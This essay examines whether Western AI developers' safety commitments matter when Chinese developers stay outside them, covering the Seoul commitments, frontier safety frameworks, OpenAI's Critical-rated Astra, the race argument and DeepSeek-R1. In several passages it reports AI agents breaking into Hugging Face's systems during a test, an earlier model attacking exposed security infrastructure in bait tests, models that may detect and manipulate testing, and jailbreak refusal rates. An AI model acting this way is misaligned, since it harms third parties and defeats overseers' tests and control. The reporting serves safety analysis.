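# Whether Western AI developers' safety commitments matter when Chinese developers stay outside them

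## What have Western AI developers promised?

Most leading AI developers in the United States and Europe have made public safety commitments about their frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They have promised to test these models for dangerous abilities, protect them against misuse and theft, and hold a model back if they cannot make it safe enough. A common objection is that keeping these promises only helps Chinese competitors who made none. The strength of this objection depends on which promise is meant, because safety measures can be as different as a chatbot filter and a halt in training.

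### The developers

Five companies train most of the strongest US models: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose Google DeepMind laboratory builds Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. Microsoft and Amazon also develop models, but they matter more as suppliers of computing power. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral AI in Paris. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou; the e-commerce group Alibaba, which makes Qwen; Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi; the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent; and Zhipu, which has roots in Tsinghua University and now trades as Z.ai.

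A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Chinese developers let anyone download the weights of many of their best models. These are called open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead keep the weights of their strongest models on their own or their partners' servers and sell access. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, and a user with modest skills can often remove the model's safeguards with further training.

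### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at the start of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine American companies, including all five developers above. It also lists Mistral AI, companies from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one Chinese company, Zhipu. More Chinese companies joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

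AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the full text, has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". Most of the substance is under Outcome 1, on managing risk. The companies promise to assess each frontier model before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds, which are levels of risk they would regard as intolerable unless reduced, and to give specific examples of what would cross them. They will write out beforehand how they will keep a model below the thresholds and what they will do if it reaches them. If they cannot keep the risk below a threshold, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

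Under Outcome 2, each company must give someone the job of carrying all this out, and the resources to do it. Under Outcome 3, companies must tell the public how they are doing so and give governments more detail. Each signatory also had to publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out its thresholds and procedures for severe risks, before the next summit in France in February 2025. A preamble adds some ordinary good practices, such as attacking one's own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders.

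Some of the wording matters for the dispute about China. The promise to stop covers development as well as release and has no exception based on what competitors do. But the signatories may change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish the change and their reasons. The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which the signatories define as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company some months behind the leaders could argue that its models are not yet covered.

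The commitments are voluntary, name no body to check compliance and contain no penalty for a breach. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. It may withhold details from the public where disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. In the UK government announcement, Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning computer scientist, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would have to accompany it. At the earlier Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four major developers had agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access.

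A California statute, SB 53, has since made part of the promise a legal duty by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Anthropic addresses such laws in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes procedures for reporting serious safety incidents to outside bodies. However, the Seoul text itself still has no enforcer.

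### How a frontier safety framework works

The developers' safety frameworks differ more in vocabulary than in design. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared three early ones, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what they share. Each calls for tests meant to draw out everything a model can do, typically run during training, before deployment and after it. Each also sets conditions under which the company halts development or deployment because its protections are too weak.

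OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set the rules for how the company treated cyber attacks in 2026. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, but had begun rewriting it by then, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI tracks three dangerous capabilities: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and the automation of AI research. It looks for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

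OpenAI sets two thresholds for each capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks, for instance by running a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on such targets given only a goal. OpenAI must not release a High model until its safeguards are good enough. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and in the 2025 text OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards.

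On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further tests that followed. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Because known flaws may appear in a model's training data, OpenAI built a fresh version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In trials led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and, on a hardened operating system, went from an ordinary user's rights to full control. On 1 September, OpenAI placed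 Astra at the Critical level, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level.

The safeguards had to address the dangers that a malicious user might use Astra to attack a victim, or that Astra might attack a system nobody had told it to touch. The second is a form of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developer did not intend. To counter malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more firmly. In tests using jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Because some requests still got through, OpenAI also runs separate classifiers to catch abuse. To test for misalignment, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard tasks and left the surrounding security infrastructure exposed as bait. Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted that infrastructure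 in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did.

These figures come from OpenAI's own tests, and the last is the hardest to interpret because a capable model may recognise a trap. Anthropic concedes in its policy that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. OpenAI also made the decision internally. Under its framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes a recommendation, management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training, then continued with smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It is debatable whether that amounts to the halt in the 2025 text.

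Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a similar chain for biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For such models Anthropic promises classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions only for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security controls. A model reaches the higher threshold if it could stand in for one of the few hundred or so specialists able to develop a novel weapon. For models at this level, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations on its own.

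### Four kinds of restraint

Restraint here means any step a developer takes for safety that sacrifices speed, money or features. The frameworks combine four kinds: testing and safeguards on the developer's own models, security of model weights, delayed or limited release, and pacing.

Testing and safeguards take computing power and staff time, and make models somewhat less useful. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the computation monitored, with wide variation between workloads. Filters also sometimes block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would keep some agencies and businesses from repairing their own systems. Safeguards protect anyone whom a model's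 users, or the model itself, might harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and no Chinese company was involved. With misuse, however, an attacker whom one company turns away can try a rival's model if it is capable enough and less well guarded.

Securing model weights means protecting the files from theft by criminals, insiders or foreign states. Anthropic recommends protection at about "SL4" for its more dangerous thresholds. SL4 is the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and it is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. Security at that level is expensive, and it slows researchers down by restricting what they can open, install and run. It protects the public from a thief who would strip out the safeguards, and it also protects the developer's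 investment and lead. Of the four kinds, this one fits most easily with a wish to stay ahead of China. It does not prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, because that requires only the model's answers.

A developer can also finish a model and then delay its release, or give it only to selected customers. This gives defenders time, but the developer loses revenue and people without access miss out on the model's benefits for a while. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released this model, built to find and exploit security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026. OpenAI said that its researchers had already used it to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun to release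 fixes. The head start lasts only until somebody else offers a comparable model without such limits. Meanwhile, the developer can use the finished model itself, so a late release need not slow its research.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities by making training runs smaller, delaying them, or stopping them for a time. OpenAI did some of this in 2026. It paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer and halted its strongest models for 11 days in the autumn, the latter according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Pacing may delay every later model a company makes, but it also has the widest potential benefit. If the danger is a system that its developer cannot control, slower progress gives people everywhere, including in China, longer to learn how to control it. That benefit shrinks if a less careful competitor reaches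 the same capability on its old schedule, so the objection about China applies most strongly to pacing. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

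## What is the argument that restraint only helps Chinese competitors?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed. President Trump did not. The United States was ahead of China, he told reporters, and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). His answer is a short form of an argument that gained force in Washington after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Politicians usually give it in a sentence or two. At full length it has four premises and a conclusion:

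1. Restraint costs a developer time or capability.
2. Chinese developers will not match it.
3. They can use the time to overtake Western developers, or to draw nearly level with them.
4. A Chinese lead, or the spread of unsafe Chinese models, would do more harm than the restraint prevents.
5. Therefore, restraint without China is useless or harmful.

Premise 1 is true almost by definition, since a step that required no sacrifice would not count as restraint. But the size of the sacrifice varies a great deal. Monitoring takes some extra computing power, whereas a pause in training delays a developer by weeks. US officials often extend the premise to regulation, where it is easier to dispute. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, accepts that China is closing the gap, but in *An open letter to David Sacks* he denies that too much US AI regulation is the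 reason.

Premise 2 could mean that Chinese developers refuse to make the promises, that they make them and don't keep them, or that they test their models carefully but still refuse to slow down. There is some evidence on speed. Ten leading Chinese AI companies launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the Indian broadcaster NDTV cites. By NDTV's own count, the big US developers launched or updated at least 10 to 12 that month. So neither side stopped releasing models after Amodei's appeal, but launch counts don't show how carefully the developers tested them.

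Premise 3 covers two outcomes with different effects. If Chinese developers overtake US developers, the world's best model will be Chinese. If they only nearly catch up, US models will stay ahead, but the same dangerous abilities will soon be available from companies that may guard them less well.

### Less benefit, or none?

The conclusion has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that restraint achieves less without China than with it. This requires premise 2 and a small part of premise 3, namely that Chinese models are good enough to cause the harm in question. It does not depend on what restraint costs US companies or on who leads. If US chatbots refuse to help with a cyber attack and a comparable Chinese one does not, some attackers will switch to the Chinese one.

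In its strong form, the argument is that restraint by Western developers alone has no benefit or makes things worse. Showing that it makes things worse requires all four premises, and premise 4 compares the harm that restraint prevents with the harm that a Chinese lead would do. Trump puts the first harm close to zero. He said in the same exchange with reporters that people who warn about AI are "bringing up things that won't happen". If he is right, almost any danger from China outweighs the benefits of restraint. Someone who thinks that an advanced system might escape its developer's control will compare the two harms very differently, even if they agree with Trump about China. Much of the dispute over China is therefore about how dangerous AI is.

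Climate policy has a similar problem. If one country taxes carbon emissions and its neighbours do not, some of its heavy industry may move to them. The country also buys less coal and oil, which lowers the world price and encourages others to burn more. Carbon leakage is the share of the emissions cut at home that reappears abroad as a result. By analogy, leakage in AI is the share of the risk removed by restrained developers that returns because unrestrained ones expand or speed up. Customers whom a careful company turns away can go to a less careful one. A slowdown might also free up engineers and computer chips for competitors, except where export controls prevent it.

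Leakage includes only the risk that others add because of the restraint. If a Chinese company would have released a dangerous model on the same day whatever OpenAI did, the release limits what OpenAI can achieve alone, but it isn't leakage, because OpenAI's caution did not cause it. So restraint can be insufficient on its own even with no leakage. Restraint is useless only if leakage cancels its whole benefit. It is harmful only if leakage exceeds that benefit, or if a separate harm, such as a shift in military power, outweighs the benefit that remains.

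The analogy with carbon is imperfect because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, while AI risks are less interchangeable. Leakage is probably greater for misuse, where an attacker can switch suppliers, than for break-ins by a company's own agents. If a company prevents those break-ins, a competitor's agents don't carry them out instead.

### What US officials have said

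The argument's best-known number comes from David Sacks, an investor who was until recently the White House "AI czar". He said in June 2026 that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) presents the remark as a warning against overregulation. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours quotes the remark in a podcast that disputes his reasoning.

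US House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium on AI development in a CNN interview on 13 September, arguing that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he told reporters that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). But he added that if companies wanted to slow down, "they should".

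Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the relationship with China on AI, said on 8 September, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", as quoted in Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. A week later he told a House committee that it mattered "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. But at the same hearing he argued that the best guarantee of safety was to hold AI companies liable for what they build, as FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports. Liability costs companies money and makes them more cautious, so Bessent does not oppose every form of restraint.

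Trump has been the firmest opponent of restraining AI. On 29 September, the day he had lunch with the heads of the main US companies, he promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI (Rugaber, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). He expected the race to have a winner and a loser, with no second place. The United States and China had just agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump was unenthusiastic about cooperating further. Since the United States was in the lead, he asked, "Why would I want to do anything?" (Mint, *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

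These officials oppose a government-imposed slowdown. None of them asks companies to stop testing or securing their models, and Trump called for "tremendous self-regulation" in remarks quoted in Mint's *Trump's AI game plan*. Sacks told the companies on 13 September that he supported any decision to slow down on their own. In a post quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he added that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

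This position is hard to reconcile with the claim that every month counts, since a month's delay is just as long whether Anthropic chooses it or Congress imposes it. Sacks may assume that if one company slows down, its US rivals will carry on and preserve the national lead. That would be a reason to tolerate individual caution but oppose a collective slowdown, which is roughly how the administration has responded. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss certain safety matters with one another. Bessent described the companies as seeking a waiver of liability and urged Congress to refuse.

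The officials also differ on the size of the lead. Trump says the United States is ahead "by a lot", which would leave room for caution, while Sacks says it is ahead by months. 80,000 Hours also points out that Sacks, while working at the White House, pushed to loosen restrictions on foreign sales by the chipmaker Nvidia, although someone who believes in the race might be expected to keep such chips from China. Sacks may therefore apply the argument inconsistently, but its premises could still be true.

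Commentators in China see the same debate as an American effort to hold their country back. *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, interviewed several of them. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reports their view that Amodei and the officials who reject his plan both aim to preserve US dominance. Amodei does want tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation by Chinese developers. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, expressed premise 2 from the Chinese side when he told the newspaper that no company would actually slow down and that each wanted the others to do so.

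### What would a lead be worth?

There is a serious case for Premise 4, and Amodei, who wants a slowdown, accepts much of it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes him as agreeing with Bessent that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger. Amodei expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to run the misalignment risks that US companies are trying to prevent. He also fears that if their systems did stay under control, China could use them to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead.

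A lead of a few months would not normally be decisive, but it might be if AI systems took over much of the work of building their successors, because a small lead could then grow instead of closing. Bessent seems to have something like this in mind when he talks of China "pulling away". He added that in such a case "nothing else would matter", including the large US defence budget. In a cyber conflict, for example, a country that could hack an enemy's weapons and power grid, and could not be hacked in the same way, would have a real advantage for as long as that remained true.

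Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, uses that example to argue that most talk of "leading" is meaningless because it doesn't specify the capability, the size of the advantage or how long it will last. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI in more of its factories, vehicles and hospitals. A higher benchmark score is also not enough to produce drones, which require minerals, factories, energy and trained military units. Bauschard also suspects Amodei of inconsistency, because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes, when discussing China, that the same systems will obey their governments.

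Pursuing a large lead could itself cause harm. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that if Beijing thought US companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan, attack US interests or disrupt the US effort before the advantage became permanent. If so, premise 4 has to account for the danger of staying ahead as well as falling behind.

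Two researchers at the Brookings Institution question whether the US and China are running the same race. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Kyle Chan says that US companies concentrate on building AI that can do any mental work a human can, whereas China mostly wants to use AI throughout its economy. R. David Edelman argues that power comes from this wider use. He compares it to 5G mobile networks, which the US built quickly but with a growing dependence on equipment made elsewhere. If Edelman is right, delaying the most advanced model by a few months would hurt the US less than Sacks supposes. Limits on who may use a finished model could hurt it more, because they slow the model's spread while users turn to cheap Chinese open-weight models. Edelman says US companies tell him privately that they already use such models because of the price.

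These critics all think the lead has some value. Edelman wants the United States to remain at the technological frontier "without question", and Bauschard agrees that it cannot simply stop while China continues. But they undermine the idea that any Chinese lead would be a catastrophe. The case for premise 4 is strongest for a large and lasting advantage in an area such as cyber attack, and much weaker for a lead of a few points on a benchmark.

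The other half of premise 4, the danger from unsafe Chinese models, does not depend on who is ahead. In May 2026 Sacks said that "the real issue is not what the American labs do", because Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months. He recommended finding and repairing weak points in US computer systems before then, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. But his prediction is a poor argument against restraint. If a comparable Chinese model is coming anyway, a US company that first gives its own model only to defenders helps them make those repairs.

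### A model of the race

The fear that competition makes developers careless is older than the present rivalry with China. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expresses it in a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

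Each team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore expresses part of premise 4 as a number. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

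Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5. In the model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Its safety is therefore 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. At that level, the follower has nothing to gain from racing. To win, it would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of about 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it has a 0.6 chance of an outcome worth 0.5 to it, which also gives an expected payoff of 0.3. A larger lead or less enmity would allow the leader to be safer.

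Suppose the leader commits to a safety level of 0.7. The follower can then win with a level just under 0.4, and it prefers the payoff from winning to the 0.35 it would expect if the leader won. The chance of disaster rises from 40 to about 60 per cent. This illustrates the strong conclusion, because the leader's extra caution has made everyone less safe.

However, the result changes if the leader is more cautious still. The paper does not discuss this case, but it can be worked out from the same payoffs. If the leader commits to complete safety, the follower wins with a safety level just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls to about 30 per cent. The leader is still worse off, as its expected payoff drops from 0.6 to 0.35. With a lead of only 0.1, however, the leader does better by being completely safe and losing, with a payoff of about 0.45 against 0.2 in the equilibrium. In this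 example, a thin lead is a reason to let the other side win, whereas Sacks treats it as a reason to hurry. The example assumes that the follower takes no more risk than it needs to, and at an enmity of 1 the leader would gain nothing from the follower's success.

Adding teams usually raises the danger. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ ÷ (e × n), again up to 1, where n is the number of teams. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. A team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins. With more competitors, each team is less likely to win, so it risks less by cutting safety, but the cut still improves its chances of winning by the same amount.

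Information about rivals can be dangerous too. With two teams and the same values, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and about 67 per cent if everyone knows every team's capability. A leader who discovers that a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks. The paper's summary presents the danger of more information as a general rule, but the detailed results are more mixed. Complete ignorance is always safest, but when enmity is low and capability has little effect on who wins, it can be safer for everyone to know every team's capability than for each team to know only its own. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

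The model supports the fear behind premise 3, but it does not show that acceleration is the only answer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technology or merging projects, and say that agreements could let the teams move away from a dangerous equilibrium. Trump is reluctant to cooperate because the United States is ahead, which would leave that option unused.

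As the paper acknowledges, the model is a simplification. It gives every team the same enmity towards every other, goes straight to the equilibrium instead of following the race over time, and contains no governments. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one suggestion was to add a regulator, and another comment was that developers have some incentive to make a system safe because it must work in the real world. If so, safety does not always slow a team down, and premise 1 is weaker than the scoring rule implies.

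The model also includes only one kind of disaster, which only the winner can cause. In reality, a company in second place can release an AI that helps criminals, and a leader's AI agents can damage other people's systems during a test. Such harms can happen repeatedly without ending the race. A safeguard might prevent some of them even if it didn't affect who won.

The model assumes that each team's capability is independent of the others', which is perhaps its most important simplification for the dispute about China. Chinese developers learn from US models, partly through distillation, and 80,000 Hours argues that they could not keep up without American models and chips. If a follower depends on the leader in this way, slowing the leader also slows the follower. Leakage would then be smaller than in the model, and for some kinds of restraint it could even be negative.

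## How did DeepSeek-R1 change the Western debate?

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this type of model with o1 about four months earlier, and R1 came close to o1 in mathematics and programming. OpenAI kept o1's weights private and hid its working from users, while DeepSeek displayed R1's working and let anyone download the model.

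The release attracted little attention at first, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says DeepSeek's AI should be 'wake-up call' for US industry*. Over the following weekend, however, DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On Monday 27 January, investors sold US technology shares. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost about 17 per cent of its value that day, or almost £482 billion according to GB News' *Donald Trump issues 'wake-up call' warning*. Investors had expected better AI to need ever more chips, but DeepSeek seemed to have needed few.

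### How DeepSeek made R1, and for how much

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general model it had finished the month before. The researchers gave the model problems with answers that a program could check, and had it make 16 attempts at each. Training made an attempt more likely if it scored above the average for its group, and less likely if below. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, for example, each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, leaving aside a separate reward for formatting.

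This raised the score of an experimental version, R1-Zero, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition. R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the team added further rounds of training to produce R1, which scored 79.8 per cent. The method depends on hard questions and a reliable way to check answers, and much less on human-written solutions.

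The widely quoted cost of about $6 million is for V3, the model underlying R1. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The total leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek stated the first omission plainly, but later accounts often left it out. Meyer's *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (2025), for example, gave the figure as the cost of R1. Bank of America called the figure "misleading" because it omitted research and experiments, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

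The figure is plausible as the price of one training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and data and estimates about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek's engineers were still unusually efficient. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips and performed no better than V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

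Two days after the market fell, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that investors had misread the event. He said Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars, not billions, on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He estimated that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was weaker than the best US models of the year before by the equivalent of another factor of two in cost. A model eight times cheaper than those models would therefore have been on trend. He also cited a report, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth around $1 billion. Amodei runs a competitor and had an interest in playing DeepSeek down, but he accepted that it mattered geopolitically, because no Chinese company had previously been the first to show the expected fall in cost.

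### Loosening the rules to keep the lead

Trump's first response was fairly relaxed. Speaking to House Republicans on 27 January, he called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries". But he also viewed a cheaper way to build AI "as a positive", according to The Daily Wire, because US companies would do the same and spend less. He promised to "unleash our tech companies", according to Townhall, but did not say what was holding them back.

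Sacks, then at the White House, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*, he wrote that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added "Obviously not". Meyer, however, pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies.

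R1 is poor evidence for Sacks's claim. OpenAI developed and released o1 while Biden's order was in force, and DeepSeek was catching up. The order's main reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. V3 needed about 3 × 10²⁴ by the estimate in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, so a US company could have trained the same model without having to report it. Even Sacks said in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* that the United States was still three to six months ahead.

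Vice President JD Vance made a broader case against caution at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February. He said he had not come to talk about AI safety and that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He acknowledged that not all safety concerns should "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). His main target was European regulation. The United States then declined to join more than 60 countries in signing the summit's statement (Associated Press, 2025).

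On 13 March, OpenAI (2025) cited DeepSeek in its proposals to the White House for a national AI Action Plan. It described R1 as at best level with several US models, but wrote that DeepSeek showed the US lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It also argued that state AI laws benefited China because they were easier to enforce against US companies than Chinese ones. OpenAI wanted the federal government to set up a voluntary partnership with AI companies and to exempt those that joined from state rules on the security of frontier models. Its example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024.

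OpenAI asked for relief from binding rules, but under its plan the government would still test models with the companies' consent. R1 does little to support even this narrower request. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in US states, but bills that have not passed cannot have slowed developers down. OpenAI also stood to gain commercially. It warned against building on DeepSeek's models and proposed a ban on Chinese models that create security risks, to apply in countries that wanted full access to US technology. The Internet Governance Project (2025) read the submission as an attempt to ban a competitor and compared it to the earlier campaigns against Huawei and TikTok.

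The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It recommends steering federal AI funds away from states with burdensome rules, while leaving states free to pass "prudent laws". It also recommends stricter enforcement of chip export controls, so the administration saw more than one way to keep the US lead.

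### Tightening chip controls to protect the lead

Amodei thought R1 made US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China more important, even though the model looked like proof that they had failed. When training becomes more efficient, he argued, companies spend the savings on a stronger model rather than buying fewer chips, so each chip becomes more valuable to whoever has it. He expected that building AI that surpassed almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers might supply China with tens of thousands of chips, he argued, but hiding a purchase of millions would be much harder.

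Others read the event the opposite way. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to do more with less. Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him. His complaint fits both readings, since a shortage can hold a company back and also make it more inventive.

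R1 was also an early test of US export controls. The rules had allowed exports of the H800, the chip DeepSeek used for V3, until October 2023. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 per cent, and might take another year or two to have their full effect. DeepSeek's results show that the controls did not prevent China from developing near-frontier AI in 2024, but not whether they could prevent it from training much larger models later.

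Chip controls could also make it easier to keep safety rules, because a longer lead gives US companies more time for caution. Amodei was making this argument by 2026, though his 2025 essay did not mention safety rules. Anthropic kept its own safety policy. R1 showed how short the lead could become, which supports part of the argument. But a government with a longer lead might not use it for safety. In 2026, Trump cited the US lead as a reason to do nothing.

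### Seeking an agreement because the gap is small

A small gap can also be a reason to negotiate. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a rival close behind takes more risks, so both sides gain more from a promise to be careful. But the US government did not draw that conclusion in early 2025. Vance used his Paris speech to caution other countries against working with "hostile foreign adversaries" on AI (Stancy, 2025, *'Deregulatory flavor'*). Fox News reported that Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a bill to cut off AI collaboration with China. Amodei wanted to deny China the chips it would need for parity, and OpenAI wanted US-led AI to "prevail".

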